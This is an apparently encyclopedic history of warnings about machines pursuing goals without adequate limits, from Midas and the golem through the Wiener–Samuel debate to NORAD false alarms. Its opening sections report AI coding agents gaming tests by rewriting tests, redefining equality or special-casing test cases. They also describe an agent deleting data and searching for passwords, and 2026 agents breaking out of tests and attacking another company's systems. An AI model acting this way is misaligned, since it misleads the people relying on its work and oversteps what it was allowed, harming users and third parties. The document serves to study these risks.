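# Expert warnings about machines that pursue goals without adequate limits, from 1960 to the AI agent failures of 2026

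## What the warnings are about, and where they began

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, engineers and policy experts have warned that a machine with a goal and too few limits may reach the goal in ways its makers never wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early version of this warning in 1960. Engineers later raised the same concern about automatic control systems, computer scientists about software, and philosophers about imagined machines more capable than people. In 2025 and 2026 there were many real cases, in which AI agents destroyed their users' data and some broke out of tests their developers were running on them.

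### A coding assistant and its tests

A small example shows most of the problem. A programmer has a buggy program and a set of tests, short pieces of code that run the program and check its answers. Three tests fail. The programmer tells an AI coding assistant to make all the tests pass, and goes to lunch. The assistant tries a few repairs, but none works. It then rewrites the three failing tests so that they accept the wrong answers. When the programmer comes back, every test passes, but the bug is still there.

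The assistant is an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Its *objective* is the goal the programmer actually gave it, "make all the tests pass", which differs from what the programmer wanted, a working program. A *constraint* is a limit on how the agent may pursue the objective. Telling the assistant to leave the test file alone would have been a stated constraint, which an agent can disregard. Locking the file would have been an enforced constraint, which the assistant could break only by finding a way around the lock.

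Suppose the assistant also deleted a folder of old records to free disk space. This is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the objective neither required nor prohibited. Or suppose the file was locked, and the assistant searched the computer for a password to open it. Nobody gave it the goal of having passwords, but a password helps with this task and many others. An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any goal. The usual examples are access, resources and continued operation.

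Rewriting the tests is a case of *specification gaming*, meeting an objective as literally stated while defeating its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the reward for doing it well. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the objective is a training or test score.

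Coding agents do behave like this. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on deterring and detecting such cheating, describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Any model that passes has therefore cheated, and leading models often pass. Some edit the tests, some redefine "equal" so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one, and some write code that recognises particular test cases and treats them specially.

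Tasks with no honest solution are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (2025) came closer to ordinary conditions by testing three commercial coding agents on a mixture of clear and ambiguous problems. All three gamed far more of the ambiguous problems, but they also gamed some of the clear ones, so careful wording did not eliminate the behavior. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of gaming fell as the models became more capable. This runs against the assumption that more capable machines must game more, though the trend comes from only one developer's models.

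*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an objective and its purpose. It sets agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to the core of an operating system, and has two sets of tests for each. The agents can see the tests that check one feature at a time, but not those that check features in combination, as a real user would need them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests try three query commands separately, while the hidden ones can use all three in a single query. Every model could reach the top score on the visible tests in every task, so that score alone does not show whether a program works or merely fits those tests.

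### Three things that can go wrong

One can blame the programmer's bad afternoon on a misstated objective, since the order named the tests when what mattered was the program. One can also blame missing limits, since nothing told or forced the assistant to leave the test file and the old records alone. Or one can blame the lack of supervision, since nobody was checking the assistant's work while the programmer was at lunch, and the records were gone before anyone could step in.

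Each fault needs a different repair. A misstated objective calls for a better one, or for a machine that can find out what people want. Missing limits call for prohibitions and locks. When people cannot intervene in time, they need a slower machine, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a reliable way to stop it. A *loss of control* occurs when the people responsible for a system cannot direct or stop it in time. Each expert warning since 1960 stresses one or more of these faults, and experts who agree about the danger can still disagree about which repair to trust.

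A good objective or close supervision can partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere. If the assistant had been given exactly the right objective, it would have had no reason to touch the tests, whether or not they were locked. The bad objective would have wasted only a minute or two if the programmer had been at the desk. But someone has to think of a prohibition before it can help, and hardly anyone who asks for a bug fix would think to add that the old records must be kept.

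### Neighbouring worries

The fear that machines will take people's jobs is a separate concern, because there the machine does what its owner wants and the harm falls on someone else. Deliberate misuse is also separate, because a thief who sends an agent to break into a bank has given it the objective he intended.

Machines that become conscious, resent their makers and rebel are a third subject, which fiction has confused with this one. Two works in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, show the difference. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, apart from one survivor. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines follow a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising people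 who resist. The expert warnings are much closer to Williamson's story than to Čapek's play. The warnings do not depend on machines being conscious or malicious. Some later theorists argued that a machine might resist being switched off, but their reason was that it could not finish its task once it was off.

### Wishes, brooms and clay

Williamson's plot was old when he used it, and the experts had much earlier tellings to draw on.

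King Midas is the standard example of a misstated objective. In the Roman poet Ovid's version, included in Theoi's collection of ancient sources, *Midas*, the god Bacchus lets Midas choose a reward, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish, sorry that the king has chosen badly. Midas tries his power on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some wheat and an apple, and every result delights him. Then his servants bring dinner. Bread hardens to gold in his hand and wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth. The trials went well because none involved anything Midas needed to stay as it was. He eventually confesses his fault, and the god tells him to wash the power off at the source of a river.

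Krakovna and colleagues introduce specification gaming with Midas and a student who copies homework. The student looks for an easier route to the reward, but Midas's wish in Ovid does harm simply by coming true. This suggests that an objective can be dangerous even when whatever carries it out is not looking for a shortcut.

The Greek satirist Lucian told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in the second century, in *Philopseudes sive incredulus* ("The Lover of Lies"). His narrator, Eucrates, is travelling with an Egyptian magician who can dress up a pestle, speak a spell over it and have it do the housework. Eucrates overhears the spell and gives the pestle a perfectly sensible order, to carry water. When the jar is full he tells it to stop, but it keeps going until the house is flooded. He chops it in two with an axe, and both pieces carry water. The magician returns, turns them back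 into wood and leaves him for good. Asked whether he can still do the trick, Eucrates replies that he can start the pestle but cannot turn it back.

Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice", 1797) keeps the plot but replaces the pestle with a broom. The apprentice orders the broom to fill a bath. Once the bath is full, he calls out that he has had enough. That would stop a human servant, but the broom stops only at a particular word, which he has forgotten. He attacks it with a hatchet and makes the flood worse, because he does not understand what he is hitting. The story thus combines an order that has no stopping point with an intervention that fails. Paul Dukas's orchestral piece of 1897 and Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) brought it to a far larger audience.

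The poem was still in use in August 2026, when the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a think-tank commentary on AI agents that had broken out of tests, opened with Goethe's verses. The commentary said the verses captured the current state of AI *alignment*, the degree to which a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. The comparison is imperfect because Goethe's broom only fetches water, whereas one of the agents in the commentary pursued an instrumental subgoal by attacking another company's systems to look for the answers to its test.

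Midas and the apprentice are both rescued by someone more powerful, but the maker of a golem has to stop it himself. A golem is an artificial human being, usually made of earth or clay, that a learned man brings to life with holy names. In Jewish Virtual Library's encyclopaedia article *Golem*, Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, explains that the early sources give the creature no practical use, because making it was a mystical rite. It became a servant in legends that German Jews told from the fifteenth century. In the legends about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm who died in 1583, the servant grows every day, and its maker must act before it overpowers the household. He erases one letter from its forehead, which changes the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") to *met* ("dead"). The golem legend adds a deadline to the other tales, because the maker has a way to stop the creature from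 the start but must use it while he still can.

History does not support the claim, common among modern writers, that the golem shows an ancient fear of runaway creations. Scholem found no historical basis for the best-known version, in which Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem that runs amok. In *Golem Revival*, Leviant (2008) writes that the Prague golem first appears in the early nineteenth century and does only household jobs such as fetching water and chopping wood. Leviant traces its later fame to a 1909 book that a Warsaw rabbi, Yudl Rosenberg, wrote and passed off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, points out that people very rarely have trouble controlling a golem in the early modern stories, and the havoc comes mostly from twentieth-century plays and films.

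One Prague story fits the warnings closely. In the version retold by the JC, a British Jewish newspaper, the rabbi's wife is busy before Passover and sends the golem for water without telling it when to stop, and it floods the kitchen. Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has the same plot, with a broom in place of the golem. Wiener put the golem in the title of a 1964 book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, but took his examples from other tales, including that of the apprentice. Scholem persuaded the builders of an Israeli computer to name it Golem Aleph. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* recounts that he ended his speech at its dedication in 1965 by asking the machine and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

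### Butler's evolving machines

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, feared instead that, over the ages, people would become inferior to machines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius, applies the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler traces machines back to the lever, as animals are traced back to simpler animals, and describes the watch as a small, refined descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. He wrote that people were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to serve machines as intellect has served humanity.

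Butler's machines have no ambition, greed or evil passions, and he did not foresee a revolt. They will keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because they depend on human beings to feed them, repair them and build their successors. Butler thought that people would lose their supremacy but survive, and probably be better off under the machines' rule. Muehlhauser therefore overstates the letter when he lists it as the first account of machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence. Even so, the letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, and Butler replies to anyone who thinks this impossible that the objection proves that servitude has begun. It is hard to know how seriously to take the letter, which also imagines steam engines courting, but Butler kept at the idea, and he later said that the letter was the first part he wrote of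 what became his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Butler's letter describes a slower way of losing the chance to intervene. Goethe's apprentice cannot stop the broom because he lacks the word to do it. Butler's contemporaries could still smash their engines, but each day they gave more of their lives to tending them, and he expected that to continue until they could no longer give them up. Nobody in the letter gives a machine a badly worded order, and the machines have no objective that anyone could misstate. The British mathematician Alan Turing was closer to Butler than to Goethe when he said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

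## Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and Arthur Samuel's reply

On 27 December 1959, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener took Samuel Butler's fear of machines seriously in a lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Wiener said that people dismissed Butler because they misunderstood modern machines. He argued that the engines Butler knew had only power, whereas newer machines could think and communicate to some extent. On 6 May 1960, *Science* published an adapted version of the lecture as a four-page paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The computer scientist Stuart Russell later restated its argument for machine learning. In September 1960, *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist whose checkers program was Wiener's chief example.

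### Cybernetics and feedback

Wiener (1894–1964) entered college at 11 and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of predicting an aircraft's path, so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. He refused to do military work after the war. In 1948 he gave the name *cybernetics* to a new field, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings.

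The central idea of cybernetics is *feedback*, in which a machine measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. Wiener (1949), in *The Machine Age*, imagined a factory that worked this way with almost no employees. A computer would heat a boiler or let chemicals into a tank, gauges would measure the result, and the computer would compare it with the intended result. A torpedo that follows a moving ship uses feedback in much the same way. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, cyberneticians saw no essential difference between the torpedo's motion and a person's intentional movements.

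The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purposes and goals, which had seemed mysterious, in terms of feedback and control. On this account, a machine can have a purpose without having any wishes. A boiler controller's purpose is to hold the temperature somebody set, and it will do so whether or not that temperature suits anyone. Much of Wiener's later quarrel with Samuel depends on this distinction between purposes and wishes.

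### Early versions of the warning

The New York Times had asked Wiener for *The Machine Age* but never printed it. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) explains that the newspaper's Sunday editor disliked the first draft and had Wiener rewrite it. The newspaper then asked for the first draft again to combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and gave up. An independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, came across the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012.

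Wiener gave two warnings in the essay. The first was that machines will do what people ask, not what people ought to have asked. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The second was about machines that learn from experience. He wrote that any independence people give such a machine is also "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that people had no reason to expect goodwill from these machines.

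In the 1954 revision of his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) named two types of decision-making machine after stories. A machine of the Monkey's Paw type cannot learn and is completely literal-minded. A machine of the Bottled Djinnee type can learn, but nothing obliges it to reach decisions that people would have reached or would accept. Wiener advised people not to let a literal-minded machine decide their conduct until they had examined the laws of its action. He thought his fellow Americans were badly prepared for this because they had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

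In a short passage on limits in the same edition, Wiener distinguishes a *preference*, a statistical tendency towards some behaviour that still leaves other behaviour possible, from a *constraint*, which fixes a feature of the machine's behaviour unalterably. His example is a chess machine that can learn. If its builders make the rules of chess a constraint, it can learn new tactics while still playing chess, but otherwise it may "change without notice" into a machine that does something else. In present terms, a constraint is an enforced limit, while an instruction that an AI model has learned to follow most of the time is closer to a preference.

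In 1954 Wiener did not expect machines to take over. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had suggested in Le Monde that a machine might one day govern a state. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to gain control of humanity by itself, and that the real danger was people using it to control other people. He called Butler's statements incisive figures of speech rather than scientific remarks. Six years later he wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer. Samuel's program probably explains much of the change, since it had beaten Samuel himself by 1960, whereas in 1954 Wiener had still described the technique of building learning machines as very imperfect.

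### A program that beat its programmer

Wiener opened his 1960 article by attacking the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in and change its policy at any time. Wiener rejected this attitude entirely and argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which may make them both effective and dangerous.

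Wiener used Samuel's checkers program as evidence. A simple game-playing machine scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of several features of the resulting position, each multiplied by a weight for its importance. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives the example of a machine that scores command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. The designer might weight these 9, 4 and 4, or 10, 3 and 2.

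The choice of weights can change which move the machine plays. Suppose one move leads to a position that scores 2 for command, 3 for mobility and 4 for pieces, and another leads to a position that scores 3, 2 and 2. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the first move totals 18 + 12 + 16 = 46 and the second 27 + 8 + 8 = 43, so the machine plays the first. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the totals are 37 and 40, so it plays the second.

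A machine with fixed weights has a rigid style, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games. It looks for the weights that would best have separated its wins from its losses, then plays on with them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines played markedly better checkers than their programmers. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

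That is too strong if control includes the power to switch a machine off, because Samuel never lost that power. He was also not a checkers expert, and Wiener acknowledged in 1964 that Samuel could beat his program again after a little more instruction. But for a while Samuel was worse than the program at telling good moves from bad ones, and the rest of Wiener's argument requires only that.

### Judging too late

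Wiener concedes that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually. But they may need years to do it, and the machine may have finished its task long before then, when even sound criticism is too late to be useful. He compares them to a driver who hits a wall before he can react and stop the car. He argues that people's understanding of a machine must keep pace with its performance if they are to prevent disaster.

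An off switch does not solve this problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, if a machine takes in data faster than its owners can, they may have the power to stop it without knowing that they should.

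Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens because nobody checks production against sales often enough. Wiener's argument about speed therefore applies even to machines that run far below electronic speed, since the danger depends on how fast a machine acts compared with how often someone checks it. The programmer whose coding assistant rewrote his tests while he was at lunch had the same problem on a smaller scale.

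The owner could have visited his warehouse, and Wiener does not show that factories are usually so badly watched. Most machines of 1960 also worked slowly and in plain sight. His argument is strongest where an action is both quick and impossible to undo.

### Winning on points

The superpowers were then replacing bombers with long-range nuclear missiles. Hong writes that a president who had sent bombers would have two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, he would have a few minutes to decide whether to attack, and nobody could recall them after launch.

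Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A checkers program can learn from real games, but a machine could not learn nuclear war from experience, because the wars needed to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. Its programmers would have to train it on a war game, as armies train their officers, and someone would have to write the rules for who wins. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

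The difficulty does not arise in checkers, because the rules fully define winning, so nobody can win and then discover that he wanted something else. A war game's rules are one person's summary of what matters in a war, and a machine that plays to win will pursue that summary. In his 1964 book, Wiener warned that the machine will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. He also wrote that a game-playing machine can take over any task that has a clear-cut, objective test of merit. This includes writing code that has to pass a set of tests, and *SpecBench* found that a perfect score on such tests need not mean the program works.

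### The condition in the famous sentence

In the most quoted sentence of his 1960 article, Wiener advises people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He limited this advice to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, because the machines act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the data to step in before the action is complete. Quoted without that condition, the advice sounds as if it applies to every machine.

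The condition leaves people two ways to stay safe. They can get the purpose exactly right, or they can keep the ability to interfere, which requires knowing in time that something is wrong. Wiener expected mistakes about purpose to be normal, so in practice nearly everyone would need to keep that ability. He wrote that results will be unsatisfactory wherever two agencies foreign to each other work together and communicate incompletely about their purpose. He offered no method for checking a purpose before starting a machine, and he wrote almost nothing in the article about building limits into one, although he had drawn the necessary distinction in 1954.

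Wiener also applied the mismatch of speeds to scientists. He argued that science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of what his work leads to. He denied that rushing to use each new power must be for the best.

### The clever slave

In another part of the article, Wiener compares machines to slaves. He takes the cruelty of slavery as given and argues that slavery also contradicts itself. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so that the slave can help him, but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposes that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated duller masters. As machines become more capable, he says, their owners risk being dominated in the same way.

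Wiener's comparison of machines to Greek slaves can be read in two ways. In the first, the slave takes charge because he has purposes of his own, which his master's orders frustrate. The comparison then applies to machines only if they too have purposes that nobody gave them, and Wiener gives no reason to think they do. In the second, the slave takes charge because he understands the household's business and his master does not. The master cannot judge the slave's proposals, so he approves them all, and even a perfectly loyal slave ends up running the house. The second reading fits the rest of the article better, but Wiener does not say which he means, and the mention of Butler in the same passage encouraged people to think of revolt.

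### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, denied in Science of 16 September 1960 that it supported Wiener's conclusions. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

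Samuel's account of how computers work was accurate, and it answers some of what Wiener had written. Wiener's unpublished 1949 essay compared learning machines to a genie that would not go back into its bottle. Samuel is right that a checkers program is nothing like Wiener's slave, if that slave is a creature with its own resentments. The choice Samuel posed, between believing in magic and believing that humans are mechanical, would have troubled Wiener less, because cybernetics already described human purposes and a torpedo's in the same terms.

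But Wiener's main argument in 1960 does not mention a will or depend on machines having one. The bottle factory and the war-game machine do harm by carrying out the instructions they were given. It is hard to see how Samuel's principle that nothing comes out which has not been put in could reassure the factory's owner, who asked for maximum productivity and was ruined by the bottles it produced. Taken literally, the principle explains why the war-game machine would ignore national survival, since nobody had included that in its instructions.

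Samuel also assumed too quickly that if a result follows from the instructions, the programmer intended it. Every possible game of checkers follows from a few rules, yet nobody in 1960 could say how a perfect game would end. According to a note in the online edition of Wiener's article, researchers proved only in 2007, after 18 years of computing, that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Samuel specified how his program should adjust its weights, but he did not choose the weights it arrived at or foresee the moves that beat him.

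Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" deserve more attention than his denial that machines have a will. He introduced them to show that a machine's apparent aims all come from its programmer. They do, but through a derivation that the programmer has not carried out himself. A machine with a harmless objective may derive a harmful step that its programmer never considered and authorised only in the sense that he wrote the rules. The search for a password in the coding example was a subsidiary intention of this kind.

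Samuel could have challenged Wiener's condition more strongly by arguing that engineers would always keep a means of interfering, or that no sane government would leave an irrevocable decision to a program. These claims about people might have been true, but Samuel's denial that machines have a will has no bearing on them.

Wiener and Samuel were closer on the question of will than their exchange suggests. In a 1952 paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener had written that the danger from machines was not that of an independent will but only that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted this remark in draft comments on the paper and said that the conclusion was still valid. Accepting it means accepting most of what the 1960 article says about purposes. The two positions still differ on how much harm people's stupidities can do once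 a fast machine is acting on them, and whether anyone will notice in time.

### Wiener's later answer

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener responded to the objection by granting that, in one sense, the designer had built all of the checkers machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that the designer had not necessarily foreseen all its new habits explicitly. If the designer had, Wiener wrote, he should have beaten the machine easily, yet he lost to it rather consistently for a considerable period.

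The book also revises the distinction he made in 1954, when he called machines that could not learn literal-minded and treated learning machines as a separate danger because they might decide for themselves. He now expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. Learning gives a machine new ways to reach its objective, but the machine will still disregard everything the objective leaves out. This describes specification gaming better than either of his earlier categories, and it removes the suggestion of a hostile genie that Samuel had objected to.

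This book also contains Wiener's clearest explanation of why people need to stay involved. People usually take part in the feedback that gets them what they want. They compare each intermediate stage with what they expected and turn back if it looks wrong. They lose these chances to turn back when designers build the whole feedback loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached the final goal. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle with which he could take over.

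Wiener did not expect everyone to want to keep control over machines. He described the "gadget worshipper", who admires machines partly because they let him avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision. Even a sane government might therefore hand such decisions over, because an official who fears blame has a reason to leave the choice to a device that seems objective and that he does not fully understand.

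In February 1964, the month before he died, Wiener gave an interview that U.S. News & World Report published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. He said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. Asked about machines that might become smarter than people, he replied that if people came to grief this way, it would be suicide and not murder by machine. He also came closer than before to proposing a remedy. He said people were asking for systems that would tell them when to push the nuclear button, but they needed systems that would tell them what would happen if they pushed it in many different circumstances, and when not to push it. Such a machine would give advice and leave the action to people, but it would still depend on people having the time and patience to consider the advice.

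### What the press and his colleagues made of it

Newspapers had been reporting Wiener's alarms for a decade, at first mostly about work. A Brooklyn Daily Eagle story of 18 August 1950, reproduced on the website Afflictor, said that if Russia did not ruin the United States, the robots would. After the Chicago lecture, the headlines turned to machines taking over. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one that reads "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another from 1960 in which IBM experts assure the public that electronic brains pose no threat to man's world. Reporters presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. They turned his conditional argument about purposes into a forecast of wicked machines, and it was this forecast that Samuel's reply was well suited to rebut.

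Others treated the subject as comedy or folklore. Hong quotes Felicia Lamport's 1961 poem "A Sigh for Cybernetics", in which thinking machines outwit their masters and scientists fear being made into "mincemeat of Wieners". Burck (1964) began *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long feature in the business magazine Fortune, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

Many scientists did not take Wiener's social warnings seriously. A Time magazine article on the new computers called him a "stormy petrel" and mentioned detractors who thought his interests ranged too widely. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the historian Steve Heims writes that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues considered him "an eccentric at best" outside strictly mathematical research. Heims thinks this was because Wiener's views, and above all his open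 refusal to do military work, embarrassed or offended them. Their dismissal is therefore weak evidence against his argument, which few of them seem to have examined in as much detail as Samuel did.

Some engineers thought the fear was misplaced because they saw the computer as only a tool. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that a computer is dangerous in irresponsible hands, as a knife is, and that nobody would ban knives for that reason. He compared trying to stop computing to trying to keep a river from the sea, and thought people should build dams and waterworks to control its flow. Wiener also believed that the knowledge could not be undone, but he worried about machines that, unlike a knife, would keep working after their owners stopped paying attention.

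Samuel never changed his mind. In March 1981 he drafted comments for Pesi Masani, the mathematician who was editing Wiener's collected works. He praised the 1952 paper as level-headed but charged Wiener with developing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in later years, naming the 1960 article as an example. He found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified" and computers do so much good. But by Samuel's own account, computers had so far mainly stored and processed information, and the automatic factory had not fully arrived. Wiener had never objected to leaving bookkeeping and ticket sales to computers, and two decades of such work could not show what would happen when people gave a machine an objective and could no longer step in. In another draft, Samuel wrote that he feared Wiener's obsession would have been much greater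 if Wiener had foreseen the computer chips of 1981.

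## Engineers on automatic systems no one can check or stop, 1976 to 2012

Wiener and Samuel had argued about a machine that learned. Most programs that governments and companies relied on in the 1970s did not learn and followed their instructions exactly, but some engineers came to think they were dangerous too. Many of the programs had grown too large for any one person to understand, and their owners were connecting them to missiles and stock markets, where an error could do damage before anyone knew what was happening.

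### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot, Eliza, in the mid-1960s. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. People confided in it so readily that Weizenbaum was alarmed. *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* (Uenuma, 2026) quotes his remark that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Some psychiatrists hoped to use them to automate therapy. Weizenbaum replied with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which gives two separate arguments against leaving important decisions to computers.

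One reason for these warnings is that nobody understands the largest programs. Teams write them over many years, adding to them as needs arise. By the time a program is in regular use, most of its programmers have moved on, and those who remain know only parts of it. When it produces a surprising answer, its users cannot tell whether it has made a mistake, so they have no basis for overruling it. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

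Samuel had said in 1960 that a machine puts out only what people have put in. Weizenbaum agreed that computers obey, and in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his 1976 book, he describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe whose inhabitants never disobey. But a programmer can lose track of the rules he has written, and the computer's perfect obedience doesn't protect him then.

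Weizenbaum's other objection would hold even if every program were easy to understand. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might sometimes get them right, but *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that they "ought not be given such tasks". Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains this view by his distinction between deciding, which is a programmable calculation, and choosing, which takes human judgment.

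Better tools for inspecting programs would weaken the complaint that nobody understands them, but would not affect the claim about judgment. Perhaps nobody fully understands a judge's mind either, but a judge has to give reasons and can lose his post over them, whereas an official who follows a program's output can say that the computer decided.

Many AI researchers disliked the book. One of them, Benjamin Kuipers, thought it raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against his field. Weizenbaum's point about large programs did not depend on his opinion of AI researchers, and Rosenberg (1980) made it the subject of an MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*.

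### False alarms at NORAD

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, watched for nuclear attack from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It collected data from satellites and radars, analysed them by computer and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

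On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had every sign of an all-out attack. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. NORAD took eight minutes to judge that no attack was under way, according to *November 9, 1979*, a note on an Air Force history website.

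NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

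The false alarms of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the screen at the Strategic Air Command falsely showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were running to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first reading, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed. The duty officer there called a conference of senior commanders, which led to an airborne command post taking off in the Pacific.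 The alert lasted 33 minutes.

NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual because their data came by another route. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Three days after the false alert, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The software it had added to catch the error failed to do so, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

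One of these alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning, when his military assistant woke him to report 250 missiles. The assistant then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was within a minute of calling Carter when the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, and the 3 a.m. call fits the time of the June alarm.

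### Did the human checks work?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. They argued that the system as a whole had worked, because the electronics produced false information but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Officers doubted the warning within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The crews started the bombers' engines as a precaution they could reverse, and senior leaders controlled all of the many further steps needed before an attack.

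In *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the false alerts had weakened his confidence in the computers but that the "human safeguards" had worked well. He also worried that officers used to false alarms would ignore a real one.

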